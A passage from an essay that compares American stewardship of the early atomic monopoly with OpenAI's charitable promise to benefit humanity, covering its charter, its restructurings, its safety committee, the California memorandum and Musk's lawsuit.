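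Attlee replied in June that Britain had joined the American project believing it would have free access to the results, and had meanwhile concentrated on radar and jet engines. He saw no conflict between the partnership and international control, because the partnership could continue until a wider system replaced it. He asked why the United States should stop sharing information when it was still happy to cooperate in controlling supplies of raw materials.

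Truman did not answer, because Congress was about to settle the matter. On 1 August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The Act put atomic energy under a civilian commission. It also banned sharing information about the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country, including Britain and Canada, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act mentioned world peace and public welfare, but it put the "common defense and security" of the United States above both.

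Congress had some reason to fear sharing atomic secrets. In March 1946 British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the project in Canada, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. A more important spy, Klaus Fuchs, had come to Los Alamos with the British team, though nobody found him out until later. But Senator McMahon reportedly told Churchill afterwards that Congress would not have passed the Act if it had known about the wartime agreements.

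Rather like Meinhard, Britain had invested in a joint venture, and the partner who ran it took the next opportunity for itself. Truman's defence also weakens his larger claim. If "full and effective" cooperation was too general to bind the United States to two named allies that had paid part of the cost, it is hard to see how a "sacred trust" could bind it to the whole world.

On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and that other countries might soon have the weapon. Britain had no alliance that obliged the United States to defend it, and ministers remembered how long the Americans had taken to enter both world wars. They also wanted influence in Washington. The McMahon Act strengthened all these arguments and made the project more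 expensive, but it was probably not decisive. Military chiefs had asked for a bomb before it passed, and Truman recalls that the British already wanted American weapons or the data to start making their own. Canada also lost access to American atomic information but chose not to build a bomb.

Britain also lost its say over American use of the bomb. Leading senators learned about the Quebec Agreement in 1947 and were shocked that a foreign government could claim a right to be asked first. In January 1948, while Congress was considering large-scale aid to Europe, Britain gave up that right and let the United States have more of the Belgian Congo's uranium in return for limited exchanges of technical information. The agreement's consent clause may never have stopped a president in an emergency, but it was the only written promise giving anyone outside the United States a say in how the trustee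 used its weapon.

### What the United States did with the monopoly

The United States did not use the bomb in war after Nagasaki. It never ordered the Soviet Union to abandon its atomic programme or face attack, though some people favoured using or threatening force. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic America would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control. Truman kept the weapons in civilian custody and in 1948 turned down a military request to take charge of them.

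But Truman kept adding to the stockpile, which by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The United States held its first nuclear test in the Marshall Islands less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. These planes could not carry atomic bombs, but the U.S. government did not tell the Soviets that.

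The United States also partly kept Truman's promise to serve mankind. On 12 August 1945, before the war was over, it published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the bomb project. Groves supported publication partly to justify the project's cost and partly to set limits on public discussion. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. From 1947 the United States supplied foreign researchers with radioactive isotopes useful in medicine and biology. Countries that hoped for atomic power got much less, both because of the McMahon Act and because nobody had yet built a working atomic power station.

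### Could anyone have believed the offer?

A defender of Truman can point out that governments with a monopoly on a powerful weapon rarely offer to give it up. Baruch proposed international management of American plants as well as Soviet ones, and Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants who wrote the earlier report believed their plan could work. For four years the United States could have attacked a rival that had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. Many people in western Europe would have been far more frightened if Stalin had held the monopoly.

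This is good evidence that the United States was a safer holder of the bomb than the Soviet Union would have been, but weaker evidence of loyalty to mankind, since a purely selfish American government might have acted much the same. A few dozen bombs might not have defeated the Soviet Union, whose army could have responded by advancing into western Europe, and the American public wanted its soldiers home. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviet Union was.

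Baruch said that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it "must have more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but the Soviet Union could have given the same reason for doubting the American offer. It had to expose its secrets early in return for American disarmament at the end, and by then the Senate might have changed its mind or Truman might have left office. Even after the United States had dismantled its last bomb, American engineers would still know how to make another.

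The opposite order would have been no easier to trust, because the United States would have disarmed while Soviet scientists kept working on a bomb in secret. Any sequence would have left one side exposed for a time. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, even a fair schedule would have failed. So the collapse of the talks does not prove that the American offer was dishonest.

The treatment of Britain and Canada is a better test, because Stalin had no part in it. The United States had made both countries written promises, but it put its own control first. It could also have made its offer to the Soviet Union more believable without giving up much. Pausing bomb production during the talks would have left its existing weapons intact, and cancelling the Bikini tests would have meant losing some data. A trustee that expects other people to wait for their benefit can at least stop enlarging its own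 advantage while they wait.

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI in mind, and some of the differences they list between nuclear weapons and AI would make an offer like Baruch's harder to believe today. Inspectors can look for uranium mines and large plants, whereas AI is already in use across the economy and private companies develop most of it. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back, but there is no obvious point at which a larger lead in AI stops being valuable. Those running a US-led AGI project might therefore always have a reason to postpone sharing control.

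American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, predicted in September 1944 that it would last three or four years. Groves thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up so quickly, and officials who shared his confidence saw little need to bargain. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five months later, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

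## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity

Unlike Truman's "sacred trust", OpenAI's promise has a founding document. It dates from December 2015, when OpenAI was a new nonprofit that had built nothing. OpenAI has since restated the promise several times and twice reorganised the company responsible for keeping it.

### The certificate of 2015

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charitable trusts includes the certificate that incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware. Under the certificate's third article, OpenAI would fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The results would "benefit the public", and the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The founders "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to these purposes in the fifth article. No director, officer or other private person could profit from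 its income or assets. If OpenAI closed, any assets left after it paid its debts would go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for public use.

American charities normally adopt terms like these, which are precise enough to enforce. A director who took the nonprofit's money for himself would plainly breach them. The promise of openness was much looser. OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and it is hard to think of a decision to keep a model secret that would breach that.

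The certificate mentions neither AGI nor humanity. Both were added later, expanding the beneficiary from the public to everyone on Earth. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of the company's restructuring, quotes OpenAI's current purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed with the certificate, the directors are the nonprofit's only members, and only members can elect directors, so the board chooses its own successors. In 2017 the directors were Christopher Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Many charities work this way, but few claim to act for all of humanity.

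### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to using "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The second commitment depends heavily on the meaning of "unduly", which the Charter doesn't define. If OpenAI built AGI first, that would itself concentrate power, and the Charter gives no measure of how much would be too much.

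OpenAI then says that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. The word "primary" implies that duties to investors and employees come second. But OpenAI adds that it expects to need a lot of money, and it promises only to "minimize conflicts of interest" that could get in the way of broad benefit. This is a lower standard than the law sets for an ordinary trustee. The court in *Keech* would not tolerate such a conflict at all, even without fraud.

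OpenAI's most unusual commitment is to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Like the Baruch Plan, this is a promise to give up the lead. It also addresses a real risk that two laboratories may both cut corners on safety because each fears losing.

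OpenAI has many ways out of the pledge, though. It would have to judge a competitor's values, care over safety, and odds of success, mostly without seeing its unreleased work. A board that did not want to stop could find a plausible doubt about any of these. OpenAI also has a reason to keep competing, because it holds in another clause that it "must be on the cutting edge" to affect how AGI turns out.

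The last group of commitments covers cooperation with other institutions. OpenAI said in 2018 that it published most of its research but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

### Who decides what counts as AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might do 60 per cent of office tasks better than the people who now do them, but be unable to fix a pipe or nurse a patient. Whether it qualified as AGI would depend on whether one counted tasks, jobs or wages, and on what "highly autonomous" means. The Charter names no outside body to settle this, or to decide whether a given use of AGI benefits everyone, so both decisions fall to OpenAI's board by default.

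In October 2025, OpenAI signed a new deal with Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, under which an independent panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI, according to Fortune. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft had reason to want an outside check because it stood to lose something valuable if OpenAI announced AGI too early. Humanity, the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's promise, had no such contract or panel. Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026) reports that the two companies have since renegotiated their terms, so the panel's role may have changed.

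### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI's founders expected donations to fund the organization, but by 2018 the board had concluded that donations could never pay for enough computing power. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says that training the language model GPT-3 (2020) took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018).

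In March 2019 the nonprofit created a company that it controlled and that could take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For example, if one of the first investors put in $10 million and AGI made the stake worth $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

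OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the company, and OpenAI says an independent valuation showed that the nonprofit received a fair price. It points to Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser, as proof that charities can work like this. The ban on private gain still applied to the nonprofit, but most of OpenAI's work now took place in a company whose investors expected a return.

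The cap also had a safety purpose. In an early 2023 post, OpenAI said it limited returns so that it would not be tempted "to capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. It listed two other safeguards in the same post: its pledge to assist a rival and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit used that power against the company's management once. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details.

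Over the weekend, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Altman rejoined the board the next March.

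Nobody seriously disputed that the board could legally dismiss Sam Altman. But it could not make the staff stay, and without OpenAI's researchers the nonprofit would have controlled very little. Many employees also had a financial interest in the capped-profit company and expected to sell some of it soon. Critics told California's attorney general that the staff had been protecting their money. OpenAI called that claim "outrageous" and described the employees as dedicated to the mission, though they could have had both motives.

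The East India Company's shareholders had done much the same when they saved Warren Hastings. In both cases, people with a stake in the enterprise overruled the body meant to restrain it.

Altman's defenders can reply that the board simply made a bad decision. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had published evidence of a specific danger. Still, a board's power to dismiss managers matters most when a manager is popular and successful, and in this case the board's power lasted five days. OpenAI says it came out stronger, with five new independent directors within months, tighter rules on conflicts of interest and a whistleblower hotline.

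### The public benefit corporation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced another restructuring. Investors had found the capped structure strange. OpenAI says that many declined to invest because of it, while those who did invest made their money conditional on a change. In May 2025, after months of criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the board said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, on conditions that included what Delaware's attorney general, in Delaware News (2025), called "primacy for safety and security".

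The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. OpenAI Group's stated public benefit is the same as the foundation's mission.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the Group's shares when the deal closed, the foundation 26 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI has since raised a great deal of money, so these percentages have probably fallen.

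The foundation still appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, so its shareholding doesn't measure its control. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the foundation gave up 74 per cent of its control, but that figure is the proportion of shares held by others.

The foundation's directors would mostly be judging whether they themselves, as directors of the Group, had properly weighed profit against the mission. At first, all of them except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the Group's board, and OpenAI planned to move one more off that board within a year. The foundation's board can also choose to give up its special voting rights.

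The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns, so an investor whose stake grows to $5 billion now keeps all of it. The foundation's shares grow in value at the same rate as everyone else's. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how much AGI turns out to be worth. If OpenAI does very well but not on the scale its founders imagined, ordinary shares could give the foundation more money sooner than its old claim, which paid out only after investors had received their capped returns. The promise to humanity is about the case where AGI does produce wealth on that scale. In that case, the old terms would have sent the nonprofit almost all of the returns above the caps, much more than it would receive under the new terms.

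Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the restructuring as "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also calls it a substantial improvement on the first plan.

### "Safely" and "unconstrained" in the tax filings

Each year the nonprofit has to describe its mission to the US tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings for 2016 to 2024.

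| Tax year | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same phrase |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and its AI "safely benefits humanity" | Same phrase |
| 2024 | No mention | No mention |

In 2018, OpenAI dropped its promise to share its plans openly. The entry for 2024 is a single sentence stating that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

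The loss of "safely" drew the most attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed it, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added the word only in 2022, although Gioino reports that it was in every earlier filing. The new mission statement is also nearly identical to the one in the 2018 Charter, which states its safety commitments separately. OpenAI describes the change as a rephrasing that serves the same goal. The new filing is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety, though it leaves critics with one fewer official text to cite against the company.

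"Unconstrained" is a more serious loss because the word had described OpenAI's position. The nonprofit had used the phrase since it applied for tax exemption in 2016, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. By late 2024 OpenAI had taken $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured, so the statement was no longer true and OpenAI was right to remove it.

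### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It leaves the mission unchanged but omits the fiduciary duty to humanity and the pledge to stop competing and assist a rival.

Altman comes closest to that pledge when he writes that he expects OpenAI will at times need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter in one way, since it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. But it is a forecast that doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to leaving the race.

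Altman goes further than the Charter on power. He wants "key decisions about AI" to come from democratic processes, not just from AI laboratories. He doesn't name a process, or a decision that OpenAI would hand over to one.

Some journalists treated the post as a new version of the Charter. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes Altman as rewriting the company's principles, and Euronews (2026) compared the two texts and noticed the missing pledge. But OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in full on 24 June 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither side can end alone, OpenAI had also agreed that the new corporation would publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

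So the Charter, the fiduciary sentence and the pledge still stand, at least formally. But OpenAI doesn't treat the Charter as its main text. In a policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) stated that the five principles guide its work and did not mention the Charter. The memorandum also leaves OpenAI some room to edit the Charter, because it requires notice to the attorney general before a change to the corporation's mission but not before a change to the Charter's wording.

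Altman promised in the same post to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If he meant to replace the Charter, he broke that promise as he made it, since he never mentions the Charter or explains what he left out. If he didn't mean to replace it, OpenAI should be able to say whether its pledge to assist a rival is still in force. The question has some practical interest because OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic, a competitor that presents itself as focused on safety. Selling more software does not put a company closer to AGI, so OpenAI could fairly argue that nothing has triggered the pledge, but the Charter doesn't oblige it to answer.

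### OpenAI's case for capital and wide access

OpenAI argues that all these changes serve the mission. It says that AGI takes more money than any charity can raise, and that if OpenAI cannot raise it, companies with no charitable purpose will build AGI instead. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. On this argument, a laboratory that had stayed small and noncommercial would have little influence over AGI, so the Charter's promise to use that influence for everyone's benefit would achieve little.

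The second half of OpenAI's argument is that it gives people access to AI. More than 500 million people were using ChatGPT by May 2025, many of them for free, and OpenAI had helped to build a tutoring tool with Khan Academy and an app that describes images for blind people. By June 2026, Verdict put the number of weekly users above 900 million. Altman defends OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power by saying they will make AI cheap enough for everybody. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, told The Business Times that the company is "not just in it for the profits" (*Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*).

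I find the argument about capital persuasive as far as it goes, but it sets no limit on further concessions. Competition justified the capped-profit company in 2019 and the end of the cap in 2025, and it could justify the next concession just as well. Altman left out the pledge to assist a rival, which was the one place where OpenAI said it would stop competing.

Free access does a lot of good, but it is weak evidence of loyalty, because a company that cared only about profit might offer it too. ChatGPT now carries advertising, which OpenAI expects to be its largest source of revenue by 2030, according to a report cited in *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). Access also does not give users control, since even a person who uses ChatGPT every day has no say in what OpenAI builds next. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* objects that Altman contrasts power held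 by a few companies with power held by users, and leaves out a market of many competing providers. On Altman's account, OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still describe itself as decentralising power.

### A share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, shortly after a court held that Musk had sued it too late. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Brockman, now its president, said in November that he expected it to be ready to go public in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

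OpenAI had not gone public by early December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, put its latest valuation at $1.25 trillion and its computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Sales had stalled since September, and investors were growing worried about the company's finances.

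A stock market listing would help outsiders by requiring OpenAI to publish audited accounts, but it would also bring in many more shareholders who bought for the return. The foundation could still dismiss the Group's directors, but doing so against the staff's wishes would probably reduce the share price, and the foundation's own wealth, the same day.

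## Who can enforce OpenAI's duty to humanity

If the OpenAI Foundation won't dismiss directors who neglect the mission, someone outside OpenAI will have to make it act. OpenAI's promise covers everyone on Earth, but hardly any of them could take the foundation to court. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can, and Elon Musk has tried to as a donor.

### Why a charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue

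There are practical reasons to stop a charity's beneficiaries from suing it. If every hungry resident could sue a food bank over how it shared out the food, the food bank would spend its donations on lawyers. Residents would also want different things, so a judgment that satisfied one would not stop the next from suing. An attorney general can bring one case for all of them.

But attorneys general have few staff to oversee many charities, so some states let others sue too. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, sets out California's history in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust there. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to anyone with a "sufficient special interest", such as a trustee. The court excluded the general public to protect charities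 from "harassing litigation", but it let trustees sue because they are few and already have a duty to look after the charity. Later authorities added donors, who can reasonably expect a charity to keep to the terms on which they gave.

The people OpenAI's donations were supposed to help cannot sue it, though someone who donated millions of dollars may be able to. California's attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name, but is free to refuse.

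### A complaint from Nairobi

On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object to OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She therefore legally represents some eight billion people, although she is elected only by voters in Delaware, which has a population of about a million.

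Suppose a woman in Nairobi believes that OpenAI has released a dangerous model to get ahead of a competitor. She can write to Delaware's attorney general, but she cannot make the office investigate, and a court is unlikely to review its refusal. She also cannot vote in Delaware's elections. If she were one of the Kenyans whom a contractor paid less than $2 an hour to label violent text for OpenAI, she might have a claim about her pay or working conditions. That claim would cover her own loss and would not entitle her to enforce OpenAI's duty to everyone else.

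A man in Seoul has the same problem, although his government has more leverage than Kenya's because South Korea is a valuable market. The South Korean government can set rules for what OpenAI sells there, but those rules would protect users in South Korea. It has no obvious standing to ask a Delaware court to enforce the charity's purpose.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have reasons to keep OpenAI happy. The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI opens by crediting the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state. Under its first item, OpenAI keeps both headquarters in California. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. An attorney general who pushed OpenAI hard enough to make it leave would hurt their own voters, while most of the people who benefited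 from the pressure would live elsewhere. Parliament had a similar conflict of interest when it supervised the East India Company.

Chris Coons, a senator from Delaware, praised the restructuring on the day Jennings announced her decision. In Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), he welcomed the continued control of OpenAI by "a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests". His remark has no legal force, and the foundation's mission still refers to all of humanity, but a politician who answers to American voters has reason to describe it that way. If the two interests conflicted, for instance over whether to share a powerful model with other countries, an American attorney general would also face pressure to favor American interests.

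### The California memorandum, item by item

OpenAI and California signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025. Seven of its items bear most directly on the duty to humanity.

| Item | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The foundation appoints the business's directors and can remove them | The foundation may give up the shares that carry this right |
| 4 | The business publishes the Charter | The item does not expressly require the business to obey it |
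| 5 | The foundation's directors owe duties to the foundation, its mission and its "public beneficiaries" | The item gives those beneficiaries no right to sue |
| 6 | The foundation carries out its charitable purpose with assets that "benefit the People of California" | It mentions no other people |
| 8 | The business's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | They may weigh profit in other decisions |
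| 11 | The safety committee can halt a release | OpenAI need not announce a halt |
| 19 | The foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a sale of control, a new mission, weaker foundation rights or a move out of California | Notice is not a veto |

Items 5 and 6 describe the beneficiaries differently. The narrower wording is legally ordinary because California's attorney general acts for the people of California and has power over charitable assets held there. It does not restrict the mission to Californians, but they are the only beneficiaries the memorandum names as a people.

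Item 8 comes closest to the loyalty that trust law requires. When OpenAI's directors decide whether a model is safe enough to release, they are not allowed to consider what a delay would cost shareholders. But Not For Private Gain points out that the rule does not clearly cover lobbying. If OpenAI opposed a safety law because compliance would be expensive, its directors could argue that this was a business decision. They can also consider profit when they set prices or decide who gets access to a model first. The strict duty therefore applies mainly to preventing harm, and much less to sharing the benefits of AGI, which is the part of the promise most people would notice.

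Under item 2 the foundation alone appoints directors, but both it and the other shareholders can remove them. The other shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use this power to remove directors they consider too committed to the mission. The foundation's own shares make such a vote harder to win, though each sale of new shares to investors reduces that protection.

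The 21 days in item 19 give the attorney general time to go to court before a change takes effect. California can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the proposed change, and senior people from the business must be available to meet state officials every quarter. Any dispute over the memorandum goes to a state court in San Francisco. Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so nobody else can rely on its terms in that court.

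Dorff and Whitmer (2025), who criticized the restructuring, had warned in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the attorneys general might end up "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment", because they could give orders to the foundation but the business would be developing AGI. The final terms partly address this by giving the foundation's safety committee a right of approval over the business. On other matters, an attorney general would probably have to prove that the foundation's directors had breached their duty by leaving the business's directors in place. Courts usually defer to directors on such decisions, so only a fairly extreme case would be likely to succeed.

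### The safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee is the foundation's main means of controlling what OpenAI releases. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business, but he can attend all of its board meetings and receives all the safety information the board does.

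The committee's other members may sit on both boards, and Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people can keep switching between the two roles. It also notes that an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently defines the committee's powers in more detail. The foundation's warrant creates another conflict, because delaying an important model for a long time could keep the share price from rising enough for the warrant to pay out.

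The public can't easily find out whether the committee has ever stopped a release. OpenAI must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, but the memorandum doesn't require it to list the models that the committee rejected or delayed. If OpenAI postpones a model, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the committee ordered the delay, the managers chose it, or the engineers needed more time. The attorneys general can ask about this at their regular meetings. They would learn most from a case in which the committee blocked a release that the managers wanted.

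A record of such refusals would be good evidence of loyalty, but a lack of them would be weaker evidence against it, since managers who expect the committee to object may never bring it the worst proposals.

### The open letters and OpenAI's replies

In April 2025, more than thirty people and groups who could not sue signed a letter to the two attorneys general, who had the power to do so. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and several former OpenAI employees. At the time, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control and give the nonprofit shares in return.

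Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that no price could compensate OpenAI's nonprofit for giving up control, because money could not buy it as much influence over AGI as it already had. The letter compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. A public benefit corporation's shareholders can sue its directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and the public benefit, but the public cannot. The letter therefore predicted that only people with a financial reason to want more profit would be able to go to court.

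OpenAI said that it needed ordinary shares to compete for investors and staff, and that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signatories replied that the board could already consider investors whenever doing so helped the mission. I think they were right. The board could always pay investors well to raise money for AGI, and the structure only stopped it from putting their interests ahead of the mission.

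Twelve former employees also asked to file a brief in Musk's case as friends of the court, which would let them advise the judge without becoming parties. They said OpenAI had cited the nonprofit's control when recruiting people like them and had treated the Charter as binding. OpenAI replied that its mission would stay the same and that it was adopting the legal form already used by Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. This was a fair point about the new form, but it did not address their complaint that OpenAI had promised them a different one.

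Jennings's office says pressure from her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, led OpenAI to decide in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. The letters probably helped, but their effect depended on the two attorneys general, who could have taken OpenAI to court.

That August, Hinton and others wrote to OpenAI, calling themselves the "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission". Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* quotes their complaint that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table" and making a deal on humanity's behalf that humanity could not see. They asked the company seven questions, including whether it would still put its legal duty ahead of profit and whether it would sell any AGI it built.

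The October terms addressed some of these points. The mission comes first in decisions about safety and security, but not in every decision. OpenAI is allowed to commercialise AGI, which it had once reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter's pledge to assist a rival would legally bind the business only if it were in the business's certificate of incorporation.

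During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which helped organise the April letter, and the Midas Project, which organised the August one. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them, and both groups denied that he was. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since a competitor was suing it. But a subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit to answer, and these groups were trying to speak for beneficiaries who had no lawyer of their own.

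### Whom the Nonprofit Commission asked

OpenAI ran its own consultation through a Nonprofit Commission, which it appointed in April 2025. Daniel Zingale, who had advised California governors, convened the commission. Its members included the farm workers' leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of a large Californian health foundation. Over about three months, they heard from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders, mostly at meetings in California. OpenAI said these leaders represented more than seven million Americans.

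They are well placed to describe the needs of poor neighbourhoods in Los Angeles or Fresno. But the commission's main task was to advise OpenAI on its charitable giving. It had no power to decide who should control AGI or whether investors' returns should stay capped, and it did not set out to consult people in Nairobi or Seoul. The UN's missions to trust territories had their faults, but they visited the places where the beneficiaries lived.

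### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California, and he later sued Microsoft too. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust (Varona, 2025, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

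She divided the lawsuit into phases and left the competition claims for later. OpenAI (2025) asked her to reject Musk's four remaining first-phase claims against it without a trial:

- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk said OpenAI had turned the charity he funded into a closed, profit-making business.
- **Fraud and constructive fraud.** These two claims concerned assurances that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.
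- **Unjust enrichment.** He said the defendants had profited from his gifts and should hand over the gains.

He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach its duties. OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to sue, and that Musk had in any case given much of the money through intermediaries. In January 2026 the judge let all four claims go ahead. Musk dropped the fraud claims a few days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

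The judge's January order describes evidence that could have helped either side. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk by turning it into a company without him. After OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it moved all the nonprofit's employees and nearly all of its intellectual property there. The nonprofit would receive its share of the remaining returns only after investors had received a total of more than $250 billion. But Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which weakens his claim to have defended the charity's independence.

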